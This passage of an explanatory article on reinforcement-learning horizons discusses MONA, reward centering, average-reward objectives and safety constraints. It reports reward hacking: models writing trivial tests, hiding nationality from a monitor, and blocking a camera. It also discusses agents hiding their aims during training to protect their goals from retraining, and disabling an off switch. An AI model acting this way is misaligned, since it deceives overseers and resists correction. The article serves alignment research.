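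With perfect approval scores, a MONA agent would perform as well as an optimal far-sighted one. If the scores instead equal the returns a human expert would go on to achieve, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can therefore exceed human performance, but only by choosing better among actions whose consequences the overseer can judge.

### Tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first task, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second language model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

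Suppose thorough tests earn a reward of 0.10 and lead to a program that earns 0.60, while trivial tests earn 0.09 and lead to a program that earns 1. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours the trivial tests by 1.09 to 0.70. MONA counts only the first reward when choosing tests, so it favours the thorough ones by 0.10 to 0.09. In the experiment, ordinary training produced easy tests and a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced better programs, with a lower measured reward.

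The second task was a loan decision. The model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably, citing a very low debt-to-income ratio, but described an English teacher with identical finances unfavourably, citing an extremely low margin.

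The monitor hardly ever objected to either method. When the researchers changed the nationalities but kept the correct answers the same, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's didn't. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, so the reward it gave up in this task was the reward for discriminating.

The third task was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent got a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. Farquhar and colleagues also tested intermediate versions, which count the rewards of the next few steps and use approval for everything after that. When they made the approval scores less accurate,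 the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate scores, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to block the camera.

These experiments are encouraging but small. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the approval scores in the grid came from a policy that already behaved as intended. In a 2025 podcast interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA, the host Daniel Filan questioned the programming result because a trivial test can be correct, so a judge that scored only correctness might rate it as highly as a thorough one. Lindner replied that the judge probably also gave some credit for thoroughness, much as a person might find a set of trivial tests odd without realising why the model wrote them. The researchers had not tried a judge that scored only correctness. If both kinds of test earned the same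 score, MONA would not push the model towards or away from trivial tests.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that only listed the expected answer for each test. Flattery can also earn approval within one response. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these hacks are easier to detect, because the agent has fewer ways to mislead anyone in one step.

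The protection fails if the approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scored the rewritten application by the result. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its text, and nationality affected the decisions again. Keeping outcomes out of the approval conflicts with the hindsight feedback of Liang and colleagues, who made a shopping chatbot more honest by having customers rate it after learning the simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight feedback can reduce flattery, but prefer other remedies because judging by outcomes also rewards multi-step schemes.

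Excluding outcomes prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. In January 2025, they advised against using the method on the systems of the time, whose faults people could still detect and correct. They intend it for systems far more capable than people.

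### What the overseer has to foresee

Myopic training moves the work of predicting consequences from the agent to the overseer, and this work can be demanding. Under Pitis's reward formula from the previous section, the reward for an action at γ = 0 has to equal the best long-term utility that can follow from it. For the two driving styles, the reward is 10,000 for a careful step and 9,991.1 for a hasty one. An overseer who misjudges the difference by more than 8.9, less than a tenth of a percent of either figure, may approve of the wrong step. An ordinary agent could learn this difference by driving in a simulator until it crashes.

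The same formula can turn any set of approval scores into rewards that give a far-sighted agent the same optimal policy, so every myopic training set-up has a far-sighted equivalent. If the overseer scores actions that gain power highly because power is useful later, a myopically trained agent learns to gain power. The method's safety therefore has to come from how the overseer decides the scores.

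Defenders of myopic training reply that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in reward. A far-sighted agent can turn a small flaw in its reward into a long and destructive plan, because it searches for the sequence of actions that best exploits the flaw. A myopically trained agent would need approval for every step, and an overseer who saw that the plan was heading towards disaster could refuse. This argument is strongest when the mistakes at different steps are independent. If the overseer has a lasting weakness, such as being easy to persuade, the same mistake can recur at every step.

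Filan raised a version of this problem that he attributes to the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time. After the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue and judges whether it will be good. The continuation may contain pro-AI propaganda. If the overseer finds the propaganda convincing, or merely expects the book to sell, they approve the first paragraph, and the system learns to plan the rest. The propaganda can then manipulate the overseer through their prediction of it, before the system has written it.

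An overseer who can't predict the later paragraphs in detail can't be deceived by them, but also can't reward a first paragraph for preparing a subtle and honest ending. Lindner's argument earlier in the interview is a partial answer: to win approval, a harmful plan must look at least as good to the overseer as the honest alternatives, and the plans a system tries first will probably look odd. That depends on what the system tries and how well the overseer judges it, and setting γ to 0 determines neither.

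### How long-term aims can survive myopic training

Even with a perfect overseer, the rewards used in training don't fully determine what the agent learns to pursue. A stamp collector rewarded daily might learn to maximise today's stamps or stamps in general, and both aims can produce the same behaviour during training. *Non-myopia stories* points out that the general aim may be simpler, because it doesn't have to specify when to stop, and training may favour simpler aims. A language model could also pick up long-term aims by imitating the people in its training text.

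Selection between agents can also favor far-sighted behavior. In one of the post's examples, developers train 100 stamp collectors side by side, updating each one every ten days. Every 50 days, they replace the 50 least successful collectors with copies of the 50 most successful. A collector that gives up stamps this week to get more next week gains nothing from the ten-day updates, but it is more likely to survive the 50-day replacement. Engineers who repeatedly discard poor training runs and keep good ones may exert a weaker pressure of the same kind.

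A collector that cares only about today might still make sacrifices for tomorrow. Suppose an action brings 5 extra stamps today but leaves the next day's collector with 20 fewer. If today's collector believes that yesterday's reasoned the same way, then taking the 5 implies that yesterday's collector did too and left it with 20 fewer. By this reasoning, it expects to be 15 stamps better off if it refrains. Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. If only collectors after a certain day lose the 20 stamps, and today's collector thinks there is more than a 25% chance that it is one of them, it should also refrain.

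In this example the sacrifice benefits the collectors as a group, but the same reasoning could lead a system to hide its aims during training to benefit its later versions. Training discourages such bargains when they lower the reward within an episode, but only until training ends.

Training might also create long-term aims directly. *Non-myopia stories* credits this argument to the researcher Evan Hubinger and illustrates it with a collector that wants only blue stamps but is rewarded for stamps of every colour. If the collector cares only about today, it passes up the other colours and gets less reward. If it comes to care about blue stamps in the distant future, it has a reason to collect every colour now, so that training doesn't change its aim. Training may favour this second version because it gets more reward. Making the collector want every colour would also raise the reward, so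 the argument requires that training can extend the collector's horizon more easily than it can change what the collector wants.

For one of these routes, the post cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which adding an outer round of selection sometimes produced agents that gave up immediate reward for reward in later episodes. A reader pointed out that one of their Q-learning agents sometimes did this without the outer selection. For most of the other routes, the post gives only arguments. Together, the experiments and arguments show that the γ used in training doesn't guarantee how far ahead the finished agent looks.

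### When a shorter horizon is more dangerous

If the training works and designers can give an agent exactly the horizon they choose, each reduction in that horizon may seem to make the agent a little safer. In the forum discussion *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, one contributor calls it common sense that the longer the period over which training measures an agent's outcomes, the more likely the agent is to be dangerous. The extreme case would be a system trained on a company's share price over several years.

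A different argument from the forum debate on myopia starts with an agent whose aims are right. With an unlimited horizon, the agent protects everything people will value later. As its horizon shrinks to ten years and then to one, it does more damage even though its aims haven't changed, because it becomes willing to improve the current year by using up resources that people will need beyond its horizon. The trend reverses only at very short horizons, where the agent no longer sees any point in projects large enough to do much harm.

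For example, an agent might manage a forest for a town. Careful management brings a benefit of 1 a day forever. The agent can instead clear the whole forest, which brings nothing while the work goes on, a single benefit of 100 when the timber is sold, and nothing afterwards. If clearing takes T days, it has the higher return when

100γ^T > 1/(1−γ)

with one step per day. The range of horizons that satisfies this depends on how fast the agent can work:

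| Days needed to clear the forest | Effective horizons at which the agent clears it |
|---|---|
| 60 | none |
| 30 | 18 to 61 days |
| 10 | 3.5 to 89 days |
| 1 | just over 1 day to 99 days |

An agent that needs 30 days to clear the forest is safe with a horizon of two weeks, which is too short for it to start. With a horizon of a month it destroys the forest, and with three months it looks after it. For a faster agent, the dangerous range of horizons is wider at both ends. If the agent can clear the forest in a day, the designers have to cut its horizon almost to a single step before the forest is safe. A setting that was safe for one agent may therefore be dangerous for its more capable successor. If a system could do serious damage within an hour, even a horizon of minutes might not be short enough.

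The forest example illustrates the effect for one choice and can't be used to locate the dangerous range for a real system, but the underlying point doesn't depend on its numbers. In a small task from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that considers only the next reward ends with a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. They still treat a longer horizon as riskier in general, because it gives an agent more opportunity for multi-step hacks.

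The two views partly concern different agents. A longer horizon gives an agent more reasons to scheme if its aims are wrong, and more reasons to take care if they are right. Designers usually don't know how wrong the aims are, and a single γ affects both sets of reasons. Suppose the office assistant would lose 1 now and gain 50 next week by disabling a working off switch, and would lose 1 now and avoid a loss of 50 next week by repairing a faulty one. At γ = 0.9999 it does both and at γ = 0.99 it does neither, and no discount factor makes it repair the faulty switch but leave the working one alone.

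An overseer's approval can separate the two cases, since the overseer can reward the repair and penalise the sabotage when the agent acts. This is the main advantage of MONA over a low γ alone. But it works only for consequences that the overseer foresees. The agent has no motive of its own to prevent those the overseer misses, and the more capable it is, the more of its actions will have effects that the overseer can't predict.

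## Objectives that give distant outcomes more weight

Designers who want the car to act on events a minute away can raise γ, increase the penalties for those events or replace the discounted return with another objective. They can also give the car a long-term forecast, or set a limit on disasters that applies regardless of how much reward the car could gain by exceeding it. Some of these remedies make learning harder, and all leave some distant outcomes with little or no weight.

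### Raising the discount factor

At ten steps a second, an event one minute away keeps half its weight if γ is about 0.99885. This lengthens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 870, so a car that earns 1 per step on average has returns of around 870 instead of 100. Most of that number is the same in every state. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a formula that goes back to Blackwell's work of 1962:

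value of a state = average reward/(1−γ) + relative value + error

The relative value measures how much better or worse the state is than average. The error disappears as γ approaches 1. Choosing an action depends only on differences between states, but an ordinary learning algorithm also has to learn the large first term separately for every state. If braking early is worth 2 more than braking late, that difference is 2% of the total at γ = 0.99 and about 0.2% at γ = 0.99885, so a small error in the network's estimates can hide it.

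*Reward centering* removes the first term. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the average reward and subtracts it from every reward before learning. In one of Naik and colleagues' examples, a process cycles through three states and receives a reward of 3 once per cycle, an average of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the states have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centering, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, and raising γ further hardly changes them. Designers could raise γ during training, because the agent can recalculate the first term at once and has little else to relearn.

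Centering rewards can help an agent learn better with a higher γ, but it doesn't make the agent more far-sighted on its own. In a continuing task, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every policy's return by 1/(1−γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. With γ = 0.99, a car with centered rewards still gives an event a minute away 0.24% of the weight of an immediate one.

In one test by Naik and colleagues, a Q-learning agent decided which jobs to admit to a limited number of servers. Without centering, its learned values for the states it visited rose from about 5 at γ = 0.5 to 1,434 at γ = 0.999, and its performance fell when γ was high. With centering, the values stayed below 1, and performance improved as γ rose to 1 over a wide range of settings.

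The results on larger tasks are less clear. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, ran four algorithms on 15 tasks with simulated robots. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 usually made the results worse. For a humanoid robot that restarts after a fall, the agent's lead over random actions shrank by 42% to 75%, depending on the algorithm. Centering improved or preserved performance across the tasks. Its average gain for soft actor-critic was 158%, but only about 7% when one swimming robot is excluded. With centering, performance still declined at high γ, though much less sharply. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports the same decline in some tasks.

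The average can also be hard to estimate. A plain running average describes the policy the agent follows while collecting data, which may differ from the policy it is learning about. In one of Naik and colleagues' tests, the estimate settled near 0.5 when the correct figure was 0.25. At γ = 0.99, an error of that size shifts every value by 25. Their second version adjusts the estimate using the errors in the value estimates, which largely solved the problem in small tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) finds that this version can become unstable with deep networks, and proposes calculating the errors in another way, which reduces the instability.

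Centering doesn't suit tasks that end. If a car gets a reward of −1 at every step until it arrives, its average reward is −1, and subtracting that average turns every reward into 0. All routes then look equally good, however long they take.

Designers must also choose how high to set γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that above the Blackwell discount factor, every policy that is optimal with discounting also maximises the average reward. But *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that the necessary γ depends on how the environment works, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Boone and Tuynman (2025) point out in *Towards Blackwell Optimality* that the threshold can also jump when the task changes slightly. For example, in Denis's distracting task with a 600-step journey, staying is best at every γ if both places give a reward of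 1 per step. If the distant place gives 1.001 instead, travelling is best once γ exceeds about 0.999998. An agent that estimates rewards from data could easily miss a difference of 0.001.

### Enlarging the penalty

Designers can instead leave γ at 0.99 and multiply the penalty for a distant event by γ^(−n), where n is the number of steps until the event. For an event 600 steps away, this factor is 416. The penalty then has the intended weight when the event is 600 steps away and too much weight when it is closer.

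Suppose missing a motorway exit should count for 100. To make it count for that much a minute before the exit, the designers raise the penalty to 41,600. Ten seconds before the exit, the discounted penalty is about 15,200. If an immediate collision carries a penalty of 10,000, the car gets a higher return by colliding than by missing the exit. This reversal begins about 14 seconds before the exit. Multiplying the collision penalty by 416 as well would make colliding the worse outcome again, but penalties that large could keep the car from driving at all.

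Larger penalties work better when the harm follows soon after the mistake. Wan and colleagues compared penalties of 1 and 100 for a fall or similar failure. With soft actor-critic, the larger penalty cut the humanoid's falls from 215 to 2 in 10,000 steps and hardly changed its reward excluding the penalty. With another algorithm, a four-legged robot failed slightly more often under the larger penalty, and its reward per step fell from 7.1 to 4.6. Wan and colleagues conclude that the penalty affects both what an algorithm is supposed to achieve and how well it learns, so designers have to tune it.

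### Average reward

The average reward is the limit of the total reward over n steps divided by n, as n grows. It has no discount factor and weights every step equally. Suppose that once a minute the car can take an action that gains 1 immediately and loses 100 a minute (600 steps) later. With γ = 0.99, the car takes the action every time, because the discounted loss is only 0.24, less than the gain of 1. Under the average-reward objective, the car does not take it, because each repetition reduces the total reward by 99 over 600 steps, or 0.165 per step.

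A loss that happens only once has no effect on the long-run average reward per step. Spread over n steps, a loss of 1,000,000 lowers the average by 1,000,000/n, which approaches zero as n grows. If a car that normally earns 1 per step recovers fully after the loss, the policy that caused it has the same average reward as one that avoids it. A crash that permanently stops the car lowers the average from 1 to 0. The objective therefore separates disasters by whether the agent's rewards recover, which may have little to do with how bad the disasters are for people. If a crash kills a passenger, the taxi company can still replace the car and return to its usual income, so the death doesn't lower the long-run average.

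Counting the rewards after a recovery can even make accidents more common. Wan and colleagues trained robots in two ways. In one, the agent counted no rewards after a fall. In the other, it paid a penalty of 10, restarted and kept counting. With soft actor-critic, the humanoid trained in the first way fell 1.4 times per 10,000 steps, and the one trained in the second way fell 164 times. The second robot also earned more per step, 8.0 compared with 6.2, so by its own objective the falls were worth the cost. (Both agents used discounting, but the same trade-off exists under average reward.)

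*ReBound* (2026) trains agile driving with an objective that deliberately counts the rewards a car earns after recovering from a collision. A collision reduces the value of the later driving only to the extent that the recovery delays it. The algorithm also uses reward centering to keep these long-horizon estimates stable. The objective makes sense for practice runs, in which a collision mainly causes delay, but a car with passengers would need a separate penalty for the harm.

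Learning is also harder without a discount factor. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) explains that, under a common assumption, the average reward is the same from every starting state, so it doesn't show which states are better. Algorithms therefore have to learn the states' relative values too. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) points out that the usual update for these values isn't a contraction, so the standard proof of convergence doesn't apply. According to *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026), the theoretical guarantees of discounted learning can also fail in the average-reward case.

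### Breaking ties between equal averages

*Near-Blackwell* methods choose among the policies with the highest average reward. Their first tie-breaker is the *bias*, the total amount by which rewards exceed or fall short of the long-run average. A single loss of 1,000,000 leaves the average unchanged but lowers the bias by 1,000,000.

*A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) presents an algorithm that adjusts the policy until its average reward stops improving, then raises the bias. In the second stage, an extra term penalises policies whose average falls. One test task is a grid of four cells where every move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. All 16 fixed policies eventually reach the goal, so their long-run average is 0, even though some take much longer. Comparing their bias separates them and leaves four optimal policies. All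 the test tasks are about this small, and the policies have only two adjustable numbers, so the experiments can't show whether the method would work for a large neural network.

Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that chooses between two loops, one with repeating rewards of 2, 0 and the other with repeating rewards of 0, 2. Both average 1 per step, but the first pays sooner. The algorithm learns the average reward separately and estimates each action's remaining value with two discount factors. It keeps the actions that are best at the higher γ, within a small tolerance, and picks among them with the lower γ. The two actions are worth 0.493 and 0.492 at γ = 0.999, nearly a tie, and 0.555 and 0.145 at γ = 0.8.

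Schneckenreither reports that this algorithm found the optimal policy on every problem tested, including admission to a queue, while standard discounted learning did not. However, if the tolerance is set larger than a real long-term difference between two actions, the agent treats them as tied and chooses between them based on the shorter horizon.

Data can't always settle such ties. In an example by Boone and Tuynman, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown and close to zero. If θ is exactly zero, the first policy is better because it earns more at the start, but if θ is even slightly positive, the second eventually overtakes it. No finite amount of data can prove that θ is exactly zero.

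Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats nearly equal policies as tied, with a tolerance that shrinks from 0.1 after 10,000 steps to 0.01 after 100 million. Its chance of recommending a wrong policy approaches zero, but it can confirm that a recommendation is right only in tasks where a single policy passes the standard optimality test for averages and relative values.

### Undiscounted sums and the postponement problem

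An undiscounted sum of rewards gives a loss in ten years the same weight as a loss now. It also counts one-time losses, which have no effect on a long-run average. It works well for tasks with a fixed end, but in an endless task the sums may be infinite.

An undiscounted sum of rewards can give an agent no reason to hurry, even when the sum is finite. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal, which is worth the same whenever it arrives.

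An undiscounted objective can lead to a *postponement problem*. Suppose the agent is next to the goal and can either step onto it or wait at no cost. Going now and going after a one-step wait are both worth 1, and the agent faces the same tie at the next step. If it always breaks the tie by waiting, it never collects the reward, even though each decision to wait was as good as the alternative. If the reward grows while the agent waits, from 1 towards a limit of 2, waiting is strictly better at every step, so there is no best time to stop.

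An average-reward agent has no reason to collect a one-time reward, because it adds nothing to the long-run average. Dewanto and Gallagher similarly point out that if designers represent the end of a task as a state that gives zero reward forever, every policy that reaches it has an average reward of zero.

With γ = 0.99, each step of waiting reduces the discounted value of the reward by 1%, so the agent acts immediately unless the reward grows fast enough to make up for the loss. A deadline or a small penalty at every step also discourages waiting.

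### Learning over several horizons at once

One γ may not suit every situation within a task. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent collected 40 rewards arranged in two clusters. The best discount factor tested was 0.938 (an effective horizon of 16 steps) when the clusters were compact and 0.969 (32 steps) when they were more spread out. An agent that used either value for both arrangements would do worse in one of them.

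An agent can instead learn to estimate returns for many discount factors at once. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* uses one network to estimate the return for each γ separately, then takes a weighted average of the estimates. An equal mixture of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999 gives an event a weight of 0.95 at one second, 0.47 at one minute and 0.27 at ten minutes. Other mixtures approximate hyperbolic discounting.

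The average is exact if all the estimates describe the same policy. But if each estimate assumes that the agent will later act on that estimate's own γ, the average combines predictions about different policies, and the agent may follow none of them. The long-horizon estimates are also much larger. For a car that receives a reward of 1 per step, the return is 10,000 at γ = 0.9999 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so a 1% error in the first is as large as the entire second return. Reward centering would reduce this imbalance in a continuing task.

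So far, the clearest benefit of estimating values over several horizons is indirect. On Atari games, acting on hyperbolic values didn't help, but learning the extra estimates often improved a strong existing agent. Predicting rewards over several horizons probably helps the network learn useful features, as Zhang and colleagues' experiments also suggest.

### Shaping and forecasts of long-term value

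Designers can also give a short-sighted agent extra rewards that point towards good long-term outcomes. The best-known method is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designers give each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and add this reward to every move from s to the next state s′:

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, states closer to the destination might have higher potentials. When the agent adds up these extra rewards with its usual discounting, the potential of every later state is added once and subtracted once. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change it (as long as the potentials are bounded and any final state has a potential of zero). The extra rewards can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal. This protects the agent from badly chosen potentials, but it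 also means that shaping can't make the optimal policy at γ = 0.99 any less short-sighted.

A different extra reward does lengthen the horizon. Let γ_short be the agent's own discount factor and γ_long a higher one, and let V_long(s′) be the best return from the next state at γ_long. The extra reward is

(γ_long − γ_short) · V_long(s′)

The agent already counts γ_short times the value of the next state, and the extra reward adds the rest of what γ_long would count. If the forecast V_long is exact, an agent that learns with γ_short has the same optimal policy as one that learns with γ_long. When γ_short is 0, the extra reward accounts for all of the forecast future value, as an overseer's approval does in MONA.

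Suppose an action causes a loss of 100 one minute later, and γ_long is 0.99885. An exact forecast lowers the next state's value by about 50. If γ_short is 0.99, the two discount factors differ by 0.00885, so the car's extra reward falls by 0.00885 × 50, or about 0.44, at the first step, and by slightly more at each later step as the loss approaches. Together with the discounted loss, these reductions lower the present return by about 50, compared with 0.24 from the discounted loss alone.

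If the forecast misses the danger, the car gives the danger the same tiny weight as before. A forecast that is too optimistic can be worse. If it overrates a parking place by 100, the car receives 0.88 too much reward for every step it stays there, and these errors don't cancel out as they would with potential-based shaping.

If the car learns the forecast at γ_long, it faces the same difficulties as any agent with a high γ. Designers could instead train the forecast on recordings of complete journeys by human drivers. It would then predict what happens when those drivers are in control, and might be too optimistic about situations they could handle but the car could not.

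### Limits on disasters

All these objectives add up gains and losses, so large enough gains can outweigh disasters, although under average reward the gains have to recur. Designers can prevent this by leaving disasters out of the reward and limiting them with a *constraint*. The agent then maximises reward while keeping, for example, the expected harm from crashes below a fixed limit.

A common version counts a cost of 1 for each violation and limits the expected discounted sum of these costs. Discounting the costs repeats the original flaw. At γ = 0.99, a certain crash one minute away has a discounted cost of only 0.0024. A limit of 0.01 rules out a 2% chance of crashing now but allows a crash that is certain to happen 46 seconds from now, so the car can meet the limit by delaying a crash instead of preventing it.

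Limiting the probability of *ever* reaching a disaster keeps distant disasters from being discounted. This probability is 1 in a disaster state. In any other state, it is the average of the probabilities in the possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is. The calculation uses no discount factor, so a crash that is certain to happen counts as 1 whether it is a second or an hour away.

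This limit has to apply to a bounded period. If a car has even a tiny constant risk of crashing at every step, it will almost certainly crash eventually in an endless task, and no policy can meet the limit. At the earlier hazard of about 0.000000003 per step, the chance of a crash in an hour of driving is about 0.0001, so designers could set a limit for each journey.

Fisac and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, use a related idea from control theory. Each state has a safety margin, which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure. The margin might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value V of a state is the *lowest* margin that will ever occur if the agent acts as safely as possible:

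V(s) = min{margin(s), best V(s′)}

If V is negative, the agent can't avoid failure. A minimum doesn't shrink with delay, so a failure a minute away counts in full. However, this update isn't a contraction, so Fisac and colleagues add a discount factor:

V(s) = (1−γ) · margin(s) + γ · min{margin(s), best V(s′)}

The flaw returns if γ is fixed at 0.99. Suppose the margin is 10 for one minute and then falls to −10 whatever the car does. The discounted value at the start is 10 × (1 − 2 × 0.0024), or about 9.95, so the car wrongly appears safe. The value turns negative only 6.9 seconds before the failure. At γ = 0.9999, the value at the start is about −8.8, and the warning comes in time. Fisac and colleagues therefore raise γ towards 1 during training.

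A car can satisfy a safety limit by never moving. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu and colleagues, 2021) requires the agent to reach a target and avoid failure. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2022) places a constraint on the agent's lowest future safety margin and lets the agent maximise ordinary rewards within it. Those rewards may still be discounted, so the car could avoid every failure the constraint covers and still give up a large benefit a minute away for a small gain now.

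### Distant outcomes that each objective neglects

The table assumes that the agent learns its objective correctly.

| Objective | Distant outcomes it still neglects |
|---|---|
| Discounted return with γ = 0.99885 | Events well beyond a minute; the weight is 3% at five minutes and 0.1% at ten |
| Larger penalty with γ = 0.99 | Benefits, and harms that arrive later than the designers expected |
| Average reward | Any single gain or loss followed by a return to normal |
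| Average reward, then bias | Differences in timing that leave both the average and the bias equal |
| Undiscounted sum | Anything after the end of the task, and how soon a benefit arrives |
| Mixture of several horizons | Events far beyond the longest horizon |
| Short horizon with a long-term forecast | Whatever the forecast misses, and events beyond its own horizon |
| Limit on discounted cost | Violations that happen late |
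| Limit on the probability of ever reaching a disaster | Harms that the designers didn't list as disasters, and missed benefits |
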